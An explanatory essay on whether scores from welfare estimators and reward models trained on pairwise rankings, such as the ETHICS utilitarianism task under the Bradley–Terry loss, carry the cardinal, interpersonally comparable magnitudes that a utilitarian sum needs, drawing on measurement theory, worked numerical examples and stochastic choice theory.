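# Can learned welfare scores be added across people? Ordinal rankings, cardinal utility and interpersonal comparison

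## What does a learned welfare estimator produce, and what does a utilitarian sum need?

A learned welfare estimator is a trained model that takes a description of a situation and returns one number for how good that situation is for the person in it. One such model, from 2020, returned 0.2 for the sentence "My cup is half full" and −1.7 for "My cup is half empty". Utilitarianism is an ethical theory that ranks outcomes by adding up how well everyone fares. Economists and philosophers call the number for one person's welfare a utility, and the total across people is the utilitarian sum. A utilitarian could apparently compare policies by running the estimator once for each person a policy affects, adding the results, and preferring the policy with the larger total.

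Whether adding welfare scores means anything depends on where the scores come from. Most estimators learn from pairwise rankings, in which somebody marks the better of two situations. These rankings don't record how much better it is or how one person's gain compares with another's loss, and a utilitarian sum depends on both.

### The ETHICS design

This line of work began with the ETHICS dataset, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. Its more than 130,000 examples test what language models know about everyday morality, covering justice, virtue, duty, commonsense judgement and utilitarianism. The paper explains utilitarianism to computer scientists as the view that agents should "maximize the expectation of the sum of everyone's utility functions".

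The utilitarianism task is narrower than its description because it uses pleasantness as a stand-in for well-being. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, wrote short scenarios and ranked them from most to least pleasant "for the person in the scenario". Since tastes differ, the researchers asked them to rank from the perspective of a typical person from the US. The researchers avoided numeric ratings, partly because a coarse scale would separate similar scenarios poorly. In one pair, biting into a tasty-looking apple that turns out sour ranks above biting into a Tide pod, a capsule of laundry detergent, that turns out sour. In another, learning of a cancer diagnosis on one's birthday ranks above learning of it on one's wedding day. Seven other workers then re-ranked each set of scenarios, and the researchers kept a set only if a majority agreed with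 every adjacent comparison in it. This left about 23,000 pairs, mostly clear cases.

The researchers next tuned language models to give each scenario a single number, or scalar. The model reads one scenario at a time, and training pushes the preferred scenario's score above that of the other scenario in the pair. Testing measures the share of pairs in which the more pleasant scenario gets the higher score, so guessing gives 50%. The best model in the 2020 experiments, ALBERT-xxlarge, reached 81.9% on the ordinary test set and 67.4% on a deliberately harder one.

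Language models have improved a lot since then, but a higher percentage would still measure only how often a model orders pairs correctly. A model could score 100% whether it gave the sour apple −1 and the Tide pod −2, or −1 and −2,000.

Chatbot developers still use the pairwise design of earlier models to train reward models, which are networks that score a language model's outputs. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard method as fitting a scalar output to pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, cautions that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device" and that its raw score is not an absolute utility.

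Other researchers have applied the method to the preferences of language models themselves. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made 23 models choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, then fitted a utility to each outcome. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the exercise with a median of about 9,100 forced choices for each combination of model and topic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), whose team includes two of the ETHICS authors, scores the "functional wellbeing" of AI systems, from +2.30 for conversations of positive personal reflection to −1.63 for a user's attempt to break the model's safeguards. According to the review *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), that team also fitted utilities to models' choices and added a technique for locating a zero point. The statistics are more elaborate than in ETHICS, and repeated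 questioning now shows how often a model picks each option, but the data are still choices between two things.

### Race places and temperatures

The conclusions that welfare scores can support depend on the type of scale they form. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) distinguishes scales by how much the numbers can be changed without losing the information they carry.

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning. Finishing places in a race, for example, don't show the gaps between runners. The winner may have beaten the second runner by a hundredth of a second, while the third came in a minute later. Relabelling the places 1, 2, 3 as 1, 5, 70 loses no information because the order stays the same. Preferences by themselves give only an ordinal scale. Mazeika and colleagues write that a consistent set of preferences defines a utility function that is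 unique only "up to monotonic transformations", meaning that any relabelling that keeps the order represents the preferences equally well.

On a cardinal scale, which Stevens called an interval scale, ratios of differences have meaning as well. Temperature is the usual example. Warming a room from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice the change from 20 to 25, and it remains twice the change in Fahrenheit, where the two steps are 18 degrees and 9. Only the zero and the size of the degree are conventions. To convert Celsius to Fahrenheit one multiplies by 1.8 and adds 32, which is a positive affine transformation: multiply all scores by one positive number and add a constant. A cardinal scale permits that change and no other. (It gives no licence to call 20 degrees twice as hot as 10, since the answer would differ in Fahrenheit.)

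Sums and averages are meant for cardinal scales. Stevens warned that means computed on ordinal data are wrong to the extent that the steps between successive values are unequal. He still allowed the practice a "pragmatic sanction" because it often leads to fruitful results. Someone adding welfare scores could make the same defence, but they would need some reason to think the steps are roughly equal, and a ranking doesn't provide one.

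In the published ETHICS scores, the model RoBERTa-large gave 15.2 to winning $100,000 and 14.9 to winning $101,000, which Hendrycks and colleagues call absurd. A ranked pair could expose this mistake in order. The same model gave 8.8 to having saved 1,000 lives today, 9.0 to 10,000, 9.337 to 100,000 and 9.338 to a million. These scores are in the right order, but if their spacing is wrong, no ranked pair could reveal it.

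### Four situations and two policies

The spacing between scores can change a total even when the ranking stays the same. Suppose four situations, a, b, c and d, rank in that order from best to worst for both Ann and Ben. Policy X puts Ann in a and Ben in d. Policy Y puts Ann in b and Ben in c. The table shows their total welfare under three sets of scores, all of which respect the ranking.

| Scores | a | b | c | d | Total under X (a + d) | Total under Y (b + c) | Larger total |
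|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 | Y |
| Top score stretched | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 | X |
| Original, doubled, plus 10 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 10 | 28 | 30 | Y |

Raising the top score preserves every pairwise comparison but reverses the choice of policy. Doubling the original scores and adding 10, a positive affine transformation, does not change the choice.

The reason is easiest to see by following each person from Y to X. Ann rises from b to a, and Ben falls from c to d. Writing u for the score of a situation, X has the larger total when

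u(a) − u(b) > u(c) − u(d),

that is, when Ann's rise is bigger than Ben's fall. The original scores make it 1 against 2, the stretched scores 7 against 2. Ranking data can establish that a beats b and that c beats d. They contain no comparison between the two steps, so an estimator with a perfect test result could have learned either set of scores.

Sometimes the order alone settles the choice. A policy that put Ann in a and Ben in c would beat Y on any scoring that keeps the order, because Ann gains and Ben stays where he was. The same is true whenever someone gains and nobody loses, but policies that people argue about usually leave someone worse off.

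### Comparing one person with another

The table also depends on a point of welfare being the same size for Ann as for Ben. Welfare can be compared between people in two ways, and one kind of comparison can be valid when the other is not.

Level comparability holds when it is meaningful to say that one person is better off than another. If Ann came third and Ben came fifth in the same race, Ann was faster. If they had run in different races, we couldn't tell from their places who was faster. Unit comparability holds when it is meaningful to say that one person gains more than another loses. Suppose two houses have thermometers with degrees of the same size but zeros at different, unknown temperatures. The owners can tell which house warmed up more overnight, but not which house is warmer.

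The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines these ideas precisely with the same test of permissible relabelling, applied to everyone's scores at once. If the same order-preserving relabelling must apply to everyone, levels are comparable. If everyone's scores must be multiplied by the same number, but a different constant may be added to each person's, units are comparable but levels are not. If the multiplier may also differ from person to person, each person's scale can still be cardinal, but no comparison between people is possible.

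A utilitarian sum needs cardinal scores and comparable units, as Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, state. It does not need comparable levels, which may come as a surprise, and a line of algebra shows why. Replace each person's utility uᵢ with k·uᵢ + mᵢ, where the positive multiplier k is common to all and the constant mᵢ is personal. The difference between the totals for two outcomes x and y becomes

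Σ[k·uᵢ(x) + mᵢ] − Σ[k·uᵢ(y) + mᵢ] = k·Σ[uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)].

The personal constants cancel and the difference keeps its sign, so the ranking of x and y does not change. This requires the same people to exist in both outcomes. If a policy changes who is born or how many people are, the constants no longer cancel, and the ranking can depend on where zero is set.

### Who ranks, who lives it, who counts

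It can also be unclear whose welfare a score describes, because three roles are involved: the annotator who ranks the situations, the person in the scenario, and the people whose scores someone later adds. In ETHICS, the annotator is a Mechanical Turk worker. The person in the scenario is typically an "I" who eats the apple or hears the diagnosis, and the worker imagines how a typical American would react. The people in a utilitarian sum would be whoever a policy affects. They had no part in producing the data, and many of them will not be typical Americans.

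Other datasets arrange the roles differently. *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (2022) told workers to choose the video that other workers would find more pleasant, and suggested that they imagine standing next to the person with the camera, so its annotators were predicting other people's feelings. In the Center for AI Safety's study, the scores are meant to describe the wellbeing of the same language model that makes the choices. An ordinary reward model may not involve a person in a scenario at all, because the annotator is judging the quality of a reply. That annotator may itself be a language model, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*.

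A score can look more utilitarian than it is if readers mistake whose welfare it measures. Hendrycks and colleagues gave their model a trolley problem in which a train heads for three people and a lever would send it towards one other person instead. The model scored pulling the lever at −4.6 and leaving it alone at −7.9, and the researchers describe this preference for pulling as consistent with utilitarianism. But by the task's own definition, the scores rate how pleasant the situation is for the person holding the lever. A utilitarian sum would score each person on the tracks and add those scores, which was not done here. The model may only have learned that standing by feels worse than acting.

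An estimator's output falls short of what a utilitarian sum needs in two ways. First, a ranking that puts a above b and c above d doesn't fix which difference is larger, even for a single person. Second, even correct magnitudes for each person don't fix how one person's units compare with another's. Suppose better evidence showed that 4, 3, 2 and 0 were correct cardinal scores for Ann, and also for Ben. Moving from Y to X, Ann gains one of her units and Ben loses two of his, so Y looks better if their units count equally. But if one of Ann's units is worth three of Ben's, her gain outweighs his loss and X is better. Ann's comparisons among her own situations and Ben's among his cannot settle that exchange rate, however precise they become, and economists have long disputed whether any evidence could.

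## What does training on pairwise rankings fix about the scores?

Training turns rankings into numbers by adjusting the estimator's scores after each batch of pairs. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023) gives an example pair from ETHICS in which somebody buys a new toothbrush in both scenarios. In one "the bristles felt soft", and in the other they hurt the buyer's gums. The label records only that the first is more pleasant.

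### One training step

The model scores each scenario separately. The gap, d, is the preferred scenario's score minus the other's. The training program puts d into the logistic curve, σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d), which equals 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as d grows. The result represents the probability that an annotator would prefer that scenario to the other. Statisticians call a curve that turns a difference in utility into such a probability a link function. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, is the model of noisy comparisons that uses the logistic curve as its link function.

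Training adjusts the scores to reduce a loss, which for one pair is −log σ(d), where d is the preferred score minus the other. The slope of the loss with respect to d is −(1 − σ(d)), so an update pushes the preferred score up and the other down with strength 1 − σ(d).

| Gap between the scores | Modelled probability of the label | Loss | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (wrong order) | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
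| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

Training changes the scores of a pair a lot when they are in the wrong order, and very little when they are in the right order and already far apart. All the scores come from one network, so changing its weights also changes the scores of other scenarios, including ones nobody ranked.

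The same procedure is used to train both welfare estimators and reward models. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) used the ETHICS utilitarianism pairs as one of its ranked datasets for training preference models, another name for reward models.

### Same labels, same loss, opposite policies

Suppose we replace every score U with h(U), where h is any strictly increasing function. If U(x) is greater than U(y), then h(U(x)) is greater than h(U(y)), so the new scores agree with the same labels. The result of the accuracy test also stays the same, because it depends only on which of two scores is larger.

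The pairwise test in ETHICS checks only whether a model orders each pair of scenarios correctly, so models that score on different scales can do about equally well. Hendrycks and colleagues could not tune GPT-3 in the usual way, so they prompted it to rate each scenario from 1 to 10, with examples such as 7 for a walk in the park and 2 for falling down the stairs at school. They called these ratings "somewhat arbitrary". GPT-3 ordered 73.7% of the ordinary test pairs correctly, and BERT-base, a smaller model with unbounded scores, ordered 73.4% correctly.

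The loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to every score does not change it. Doubling every score lowers the loss on a correctly ordered pair with a gap of 1 from 0.313 to 0.127. If the labels are consistent with one another, a model that orders every training pair correctly can always lower its loss by scaling up its scores, so no finite set of scores minimizes the loss.

Two sets of scores can have perfect accuracy and the same loss but differ on which policy is better. If the training data contain the three adjacent comparisons among the four situations a, b, c and d, ranked from best to worst, the original scores of 4, 3, 2 and 0 have a total loss of 0.753. Stretching the top gap to give 10, 3, 2 and 0 lowers the loss to 0.441, as does stretching the middle gap to give 10, 9, 2 and 0. Policy X is better under the first set of stretched scores (10 against 5), but policy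 Y is better under the second (11 against 10).

In practice, the stretching stops because training ends after a limited number of passes through the data. Regularisation, such as the weight decay of 0.01 that Hendrycks and colleagues used, also restrains the scores by pulling the network's weights towards zero. The architecture determines which scores can move independently. These choices set the spacing between scores, but developers usually make them to improve accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues report each model's best run by accuracy, which does not measure spacing.

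A simplified case shows how the resulting spacing can depend on which scenarios workers happen to write. Let the four scores move freely, but cap the distance from a to d at 4 points. Widening a gap reduces the loss by less as the gap grows, so the total loss is lowest when the three gaps are equal, at 1.33 points each. Now suppose a worker writes two more scenarios that fall between a and b, and others rank them. There are now five gaps instead of three, each of 0.8 points, so the distance from a to b grows to 2.4 while the distance from c to d shrinks to 0.8. Ann's rise used to equal Ben's fall and is now three times as large, although their welfare has not changed. A real network with weight decay is messier than this.

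In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) offer a general way to diagnose such problems. They group together all the reward functions that would produce the same data, even if the data were unlimited. If two functions in a group give different results in some application, that kind of data can't determine which result is right. The two stretched scales above belong to the same group for ranking data, but they give different utilitarian sums.

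Their theorems concern comparisons between trajectories, which are sequences of actions and results. When an annotator always prefers the trajectory with more reward, how much the comparisons reveal depends on the task. In the most favourable tasks only the unit of reward stays open. In the least favourable, any order-preserving change that keeps zero in place fits the data equally well. The favourable cases are possible because a trajectory's value is a sum over its steps, so ranking one large reward against two small ones carries some information about size. An ETHICS scenario gets a single score, with no smaller rewards to add up. (Skalse and colleagues also show that comparisons with logistic noise can reveal magnitudes, if every pair comes up many times, but the ETHICS training data have one label per pair.)

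### Why developers can live with this

A developer choosing the best of several chatbot replies doesn't need to know how far apart their scores are. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model used this way needs only "order consistency", meaning that its scores rank responses in the same order as the true rewards. They propose replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with an ordinary classifier that predicts whether each response is a winner or a loser, and they compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs. If a method can choose the best reply without the Bradley–Terry probabilities, that choice evidently doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores.

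The choice of scale matters when developers do arithmetic with the scores. Any increasing transformation preserves the rankings, but the choice of transformation affects what a sum of scores means. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) covers adding the outputs of several reward models, one for each desired property. It proposes centring the scores and taking the logarithm of their logistic value before adding, so that the sum relates to the probability that a response is good in every respect. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) also argues against plain sums, because several small gains can hide one very bad score. It uses a curve from economics that gives extra weight to improvements in low scores. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-$N$* (2026) subtracts a penalty for waiting from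 the quality of a reply. Because it is unclear what subtracting from a raw score would mean, the method replaces each reply's score with the share of the model's other replies that it would beat.

These papers combine properties of a reply, or quality and delay, whereas a utilitarian combines the welfare of different people. But they show that when somebody needs magnitudes from a scale that came from rankings, the designer picks a curve to produce them. The three curves would space the same raw scores differently, and each suits its own purpose. For example, a win rate depends on how often the model produces replies of each quality, so many mediocre replies would spread out the middle of the scale. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) argues that training should capture the relative "distance" between responses as well as which one wins.

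### The appeal to affine uniqueness

Hendrycks and colleagues had a second reason for avoiding numeric ratings. They did not use regression, which trains a model to predict a given number, because "utilities are defined up to a positive affine transformation", for which they cite John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose book founded the modern theory of expected utility. Presumably they meant that the zero and the unit of utility are arbitrary, so a worker has no correct number to write down.

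This is a weak reason to avoid regression. Temperature has an arbitrary zero and unit too, and people predict it every day after agreeing on two fixed points. The researchers could have set one unpleasant scenario at 0 and one pleasant scenario at 100, then asked workers to place the rest. (Their worry about coarse scales is a better reason.)

The remark also credits the scores with more structure than the data contain. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived that uniqueness from choices between gambles, and the ETHICS workers did not choose between gambles. They ranked descriptions of things that had simply happened. The affine property matches neither the labels nor the loss:

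| What has to stay the same | Changes to the scores that are allowed |
|---|---|
| The labels and the accuracy test | Any strictly increasing relabelling |
| A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility's account of choices between gambles | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant |
| The training loss | Adding a constant |

Reading the scores as cardinal relies on the middle row, but the workers' answers support only the first. The bottom row looks stricter than either, but that strictness is no evidence about anyone's welfare, because the loss is sensitive to the unit only because the logistic curve is assumed to have a fixed steepness. Sun and colleagues note that a scale constant for the noise can be absorbed into the utilities, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) likewise obtains the Bradley–Terry model from a more general one only under specific assumptions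 about the distribution of rewards.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not add the scores across people, and they warn that the printed utilities are "not ground truth". But their cleaning process removed one possible clue to magnitude, because a four-to-three majority among the seven checkers produced the same label as a unanimous vote. Disagreement might indicate how close two scenarios are, but the training labels do not record it.

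### Islands of comparison

The ETHICS labels do not even fix a complete ranking of the scenarios, contrary to what we have assumed so far. In the comparison graph, each scenario is a dot, and a line joins any two scenarios that workers ranked against each other. The labels fix the order of two scenarios only if a chain of lines connects them and every comparison in the chain points the same way.

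The ETHICS workers ranked scenarios that they had written together as a set. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers made some pairs similar by collecting sets with the same first sentence. The pairs in a copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, fit this description. One ranks getting chased by a monkey at the zoo above getting chased by a lion. Another ranks a zoo visit where the zoo closed early above one that ended when a lion got loose. We can't tell from these labels whether the monkey is worse than the early closing. Unless sets share a scenario, the graph of comparisons consists of thousands of small, disconnected groups.

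The training loss does not determine how two sets of scenarios score relative to each other if no training pair connects them. Adding 50 points to every scenario in one set and subtracting 50 from every scenario in the other leaves the gaps within each set unchanged, so the labels, and the accuracy and loss on those pairs, also stay the same. The order between unrelated scenarios therefore comes from the network's extrapolation. Evaluating a policy that moves someone out of a boring job and into a painful illness requires this kind of comparison.

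Extrapolation can go badly wrong. RoBERTa-large, the ETHICS model whose scores the paper prints, rated "Everyone on Earth died" above a severe car accident. It gave the same score, −7.9, to a kiss from an ugly stranger and to leaving the lever alone while a train heads for three people. A newer model would probably avoid these mistakes because it has learned more about the world from text. But its answers would still come from that earlier learning rather than from the rankings, since no worker compared the kiss with leaving the lever alone.

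Reward models have the same gap in their data. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that a reward model's zero is arbitrary for each prompt, because annotators normally compare two replies to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues point out that each reply typically appears in only one comparison, which gives N/2 comparisons for N replies. Linking all the replies would take at least N − 1 comparisons, so they remain in separate pairs. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public chatbot contest that used more than 1.7 million comparisons to rank 130 models, an average of over 26,000 matches per model.

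They suggest letting annotators compare replies to different prompts, and they found no theoretical reason against it. Welfare researchers could likewise ask workers to rank the sour apple against the late homework. Mazeika and colleagues draw pairs from a single pool of 500 outcomes, so their design already allows any outcome to be compared with any other. More comparisons of this kind would determine more of the scores' order, but no more of the spacing between them.

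### How trained models space their scores

Training doesn't seem to settle on a natural spacing between scores, because similar models can spread their scores very differently. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open-source reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" (A token is a word or a piece of one.) The average score ranged from −30.4 for one model to 16.6 for another. The variance, which measures how widely the scores spread, ranged from less than 0.001 to 11.99. Two versions of a model from the same developer, with the same base model and size, had variances of 11.99 and 1.02.

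Scores that differ only in average and variance can be converted into one another, as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings can. Skewness, which measures how lopsided a set of scores is, stays the same when the zero or the unit changes, so two models whose scores differed only in those ways would have equal skewness. Christian and colleagues reported a skewness of 0.88 for one of the sister models and 0.07 for the other, and up to 1.76 among the rest, so no choice of zero and unit can make these scales match. The models differed in their training and also disagreed about the order of the tokens, so this is not a clean test of how much one set of labels determines. It does rule out treating any one model's spacing as standard.

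The wording of the question also affected the spacing of the scores. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing, most of the models separated positive words more sharply than negative ones. When it asked for the worst thing, the average pattern reversed, though only half of the individual models showed the reversal. Christian and colleagues suspect that asking annotators which response is better, and never which is worse, may stretch the upper part of the scale and compress the lower part. That bias would be unfortunate in a welfare estimator, because the lower part of its scale represents suffering.

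Answers that ought to tie provide a second kind of evidence. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that asks for the name of a winner at Wimbledon 2019. Several players are correct answers because the tournament has singles and doubles events. One leading reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both won. Jack Sock, who did not win, got −18.8. The gap between the two equally good answers is 18 points, far larger than the half-point gap between Farah and Sock, which puts the wrong answer ahead.

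That example includes a ranking error, but Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the problem can remain even when the ranking is perfect. Suppose that true quality comes in whole-number levels, and that a model's score equals the true level plus an error of less than half a level. A reply at level 3 then scores between 2.5 and 3.5, and one at level 2 scores between 1.5 and 2.5, so the better reply always scores higher. But two replies at level 3 can still score almost a full level apart. The model would get 100% on a benchmark that compares only better replies with worse ones. When scores are added across people, the same errors could make a policy that leaves everyone exactly as well off look like a large gain or loss. The pairwise loss does not penalize these errors because it has no label for "equally good".

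### Could a smooth network find the right spacing anyway?

In the examples with Ann and Ben, scores can take any values that respect the order. A defender of learned scores can reply that real networks are more constrained, because they tend to give similar scores to similar descriptions and training tends to find fairly smooth functions. Of all the scales that fit the labels, training may therefore produce a sensible one.

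Older work on embeddings gives this reply some appeal. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text. Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, took an OpenAI embedding model not tuned on ETHICS and found the single direction along which its embeddings of the scenarios varied most. Ranking scenarios by their position along that direction ordered 73.9% of the test pairs correctly, close to the 74.6% of a BERT-large model tuned on the whole training set. With 300 directions the figure rose to 81.84%, and the paper cites 88% for prompting GPT-4. The labels served mainly to decide which end of the single direction was pleasant, so the spacing along it cannot depend on when someone stopped minimising the pairwise loss. The spacing might reflect something about how people write about pleasure and pain.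 But Freire and colleagues tested only the order, and the distance between two embeddings along a line need not be proportional to a difference in welfare.

Sun and colleagues state the smoothness reply most precisely. They prove that, with enough comparisons, a neural network's score differences approach the true reward differences across most of the embedding space. The theorem assumes that a true reward exists, that it varies smoothly with the embedding, that the network comes close to the best fit, and that annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry curve. Smoothness lets the network pool information from similar pairs, so it needn't see each pair many times. The magnitudes of the differences come from the Bradley–Terry assumption, which links how often annotators disagree about a pair to the difference in reward.

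The ETHICS labels are a poor match for that theorem because the dataset consists of clear cases, with the disagreement filtered out. The theorem's bound on the error in a score difference includes the factor 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is close to the probability that an annotator prefers one option. This factor grows as annotators agree more, from 4 at p = 0.5 to about 101 at 0.99 and about 1,001 at 0.999. Sun and colleagues conclude that comparisons should involve options of fairly similar value.

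Without informative disagreement, smoothness constrains the scores much less. If U is a smooth function of the text, so are e^U and any other smooth increasing function of U, and they all order the scenarios identically. A preference for smooth functions can rule out an erratic scale, but it cannot distinguish a scale that rises steadily from one that rises sharply near the top, and that difference changed the choice between policies X and Y. Similarity of text is also an unreliable guide to similarity of welfare. One ETHICS pair compares losing a dog with losing a pencil in sentences that differ by a single word.

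The reply could still be right. To check it, researchers could train many networks on the same labels, varying the architecture, regularisation, stopping time and random starting point, then see whether the ratios between gaps agree. Hendrycks and colleagues tuned four networks on the same pairs but printed the scores of only one. Agreement would show that the spacing is stable, though the networks might all share a bias from the text they learned from. The researchers would also need independent judgements of size, such as whether the step from b to a is bigger than the step from d to c, on scenarios the networks had not seen.

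## Can the frequency of disagreement reveal how much better one outcome is?

A single ranking doesn't show how much better one option is than another, but people don't always give the same answer when asked the same question again. Someone might choose eating an apple over eating a laundry capsule a hundred times out of a hundred, but a walk in the park over a nap only sixty times. This suggests that the gap between the first two options is larger. If so, researchers can learn about the size of such gaps by asking each question many times and counting the answers.

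Psychologists have measured sensations this way since Gustav Fechner's work in the nineteenth century. Davidson and Marschak (1958) applied the method to utility in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*. They quote an old rule from psychology, "equally often noticed differences are equal", with the proviso "unless noticed always or never". Most economists of the time held instead that choices show only how a person orders the options, a doctrine that Baccelli and Mongin (2016) call ordinalism in *Choice-based cardinal utility*.

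### From choice rates to utility gaps

A random utility model gives each option a fixed utility, u, plus noise that changes from one choice to the next. The person picks the option with the higher total. The noise rarely reverses the order when u(x) is far above u(y), so the person nearly always picks x, but they often pick y when the two utilities are close.

The exact chance depends on the shape of the noise. The psychologist Louis Thurstone used the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a model of this type to the choices of language models:

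P(x over y) = Φ([u(x) − u(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, and σ(x) is the size of the noise in x. The Bradley–Terry model results from noise with a slightly lopsided distribution, the Gumbel, because the difference between two such noises follows the logistic curve:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−[u(x) − u(y)]/s),

where s is the size of the noise. Writing p for this probability and solving for the gap gives

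ln[p / (1 − p)] = [u(x) − u(y)] / s.

Researchers can estimate the left side, the log-odds, by counting answers. Those answers can reveal only the right side, which stays the same if we add a constant to every utility or double both s and every utility. The answers therefore fix utilities up to an added constant, in units of the noise. If s is the same for every pair, they also fix the ratio between any two gaps, which makes the scale cardinal for that person. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, confirm that enough Bradley–Terry comparisons from one set of utilities would recover them up to an added constant.

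This is the best argument for inferring magnitudes from comparisons, and it is a good one, but it depends on the link function. The next table shows the gap that each preference rate implies, in units of the gap at 75%. The linear curve assumes that the rate rises in proportion to the gap until it reaches 100%.

| Preference rate | Logistic curve | Normal curve | Linear curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
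| 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.60 |
| 99% | 4.18 | 3.45 | 1.96 |
| 99.9% | 6.29 | 4.58 | 2.00 |

The logistic and normal curves give similar results for close calls but diverge for clear cases. Suppose everyone's units are equal, and a policy moves one person up by a gap with a 99% preference rate and four people down by a gap with a 75% rate each. If the 75% gap counts as one unit, the losses total 4. The gain is 4.18 under the logistic curve, so the policy raises total welfare, but 3.45 under the normal curve, so the policy lowers it.

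A wrong link curve does less harm to conclusions about order than to a utilitarian sum, which also needs the sizes of the differences in value. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) generated comparisons with a linear link and gave them to learning algorithms that mostly assumed a logistic one. Most of the algorithms performed significantly worse. One still learned useful behaviour because it got the sign of each difference right, although the size "could be arbitrary". Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, also warns that a wrong link can bias inferred rewards, and trains language models without assuming any particular link.

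### Letting the data choose the curve

Chains of comparisons offer a partial test of the link. Suppose a beats b 75% of the time, and b beats c 75% of the time. Under the logistic curve the odds multiply, so a should beat c with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. The normal curve predicts 91%, and the linear curve 100%. A modest experiment could rule out the linear curve. Distinguishing the logistic curve from the normal curve would take roughly 5,000 answers about a and c, even if the two 75% rates were known exactly.

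With enough options, researchers need not assume a particular curve relating utility gaps to choice rates. If someone picks a over m as often as m over b, then m lies halfway between a and b in utility, as long as larger gaps always produce higher rates. Repeatedly halving the intervals this way gives a utility scale with equal steps. Researchers can then find the curve's shape by plotting choice rates against gaps on that scale.

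Gérard Debreu supplied the general theorem in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). Davidson and Marschak set out its three conditions:

1. The options are plentiful. If b beats a at least as often as some rate q, and c beats a no more often than q, then some option d beats a at exactly the rate q.
2. If a beats b at least as often as c beats d, then a beats c at least as often as b beats d.
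3. The rate at which x beats z depends continuously on the rates at which x beats y and y beats z.

The second, called the quadruple condition, is the most important of the three. If utilities exist, its first half means that u(a) − u(b) is at least u(c) − u(d). Rearranging gives u(a) − u(c) is at least u(b) − u(d), which is the second half. When all three conditions hold, there is a utility function whose differences have the same order as the choice rates, and it is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

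Davidson and Marschak also tried to test the theory on people. In a pilot study, subjects who saw the same pair of small money wagers again almost always repeated their choice, so nearly every rate would have been 0 or 1. The researchers suspected that the subjects remembered their answers, so in the main experiment 17 Stanford students made 319 choices each and never saw the same pair twice.

That design ruled out measuring any single rate, so the researchers looked for cycles, in which a student chose a over b, b over c, and c over a. Random choosing would produce a cycle in 25% of triples. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if people choose a over b and b over c at least half the time each, they choose a over c at least as often as they make either of those choices. The researchers calculated that people who satisfy this condition would produce cycles in 13.75% of triples, assuming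 that all choice rates compatible with it are equally likely. The students averaged 10.4 cycles in 76 triples, or 13.7%. The result fits the theory well, but the test covers only one consequence of the quadruple condition.

A counterexample from the statistician Leonard Savage would pass the same test. As Baccelli and Mongin recount it, a boy wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, leaning slightly towards the pony. He also wavers between the pony and a fancier bicycle, leaning slightly towards the bicycle. But he always chooses the fancier bicycle over the ordinary one without hesitating. If each slight lean means choosing that option 55% of the time, all three curves predict that he would choose the fancier bicycle over the ordinary one only about 60% of the time. The bicycles are easy to compare because they are alike in most respects and one is plainly better, whereas a pony has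 different attractions.

Savage's example applies to ETHICS, where being chased at the zoo by a monkey or by a lion differs in only one detail, like the choice between two bicycles. The rate at which people prefer the monkey would partly reflect how easy the two sentences are to compare.

In worse cases, no logistic curve could produce the preference rates. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, notes that human preferences can run in cycles when different attributes dominate different comparisons. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example in which b beats c 35.6% of the time and c beats d 5.6% of the time. Under a logistic curve, b would then beat d about 3% of the time, but in the example it does so 98% of the time.

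*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) describes a procedure that finds the Bradley–Terry scores closest to the observed log-odds. The procedure returns scores even if the Bradley–Terry model is false. To test the model, researchers have to compare its predictions with preference rates they left out of the fit.

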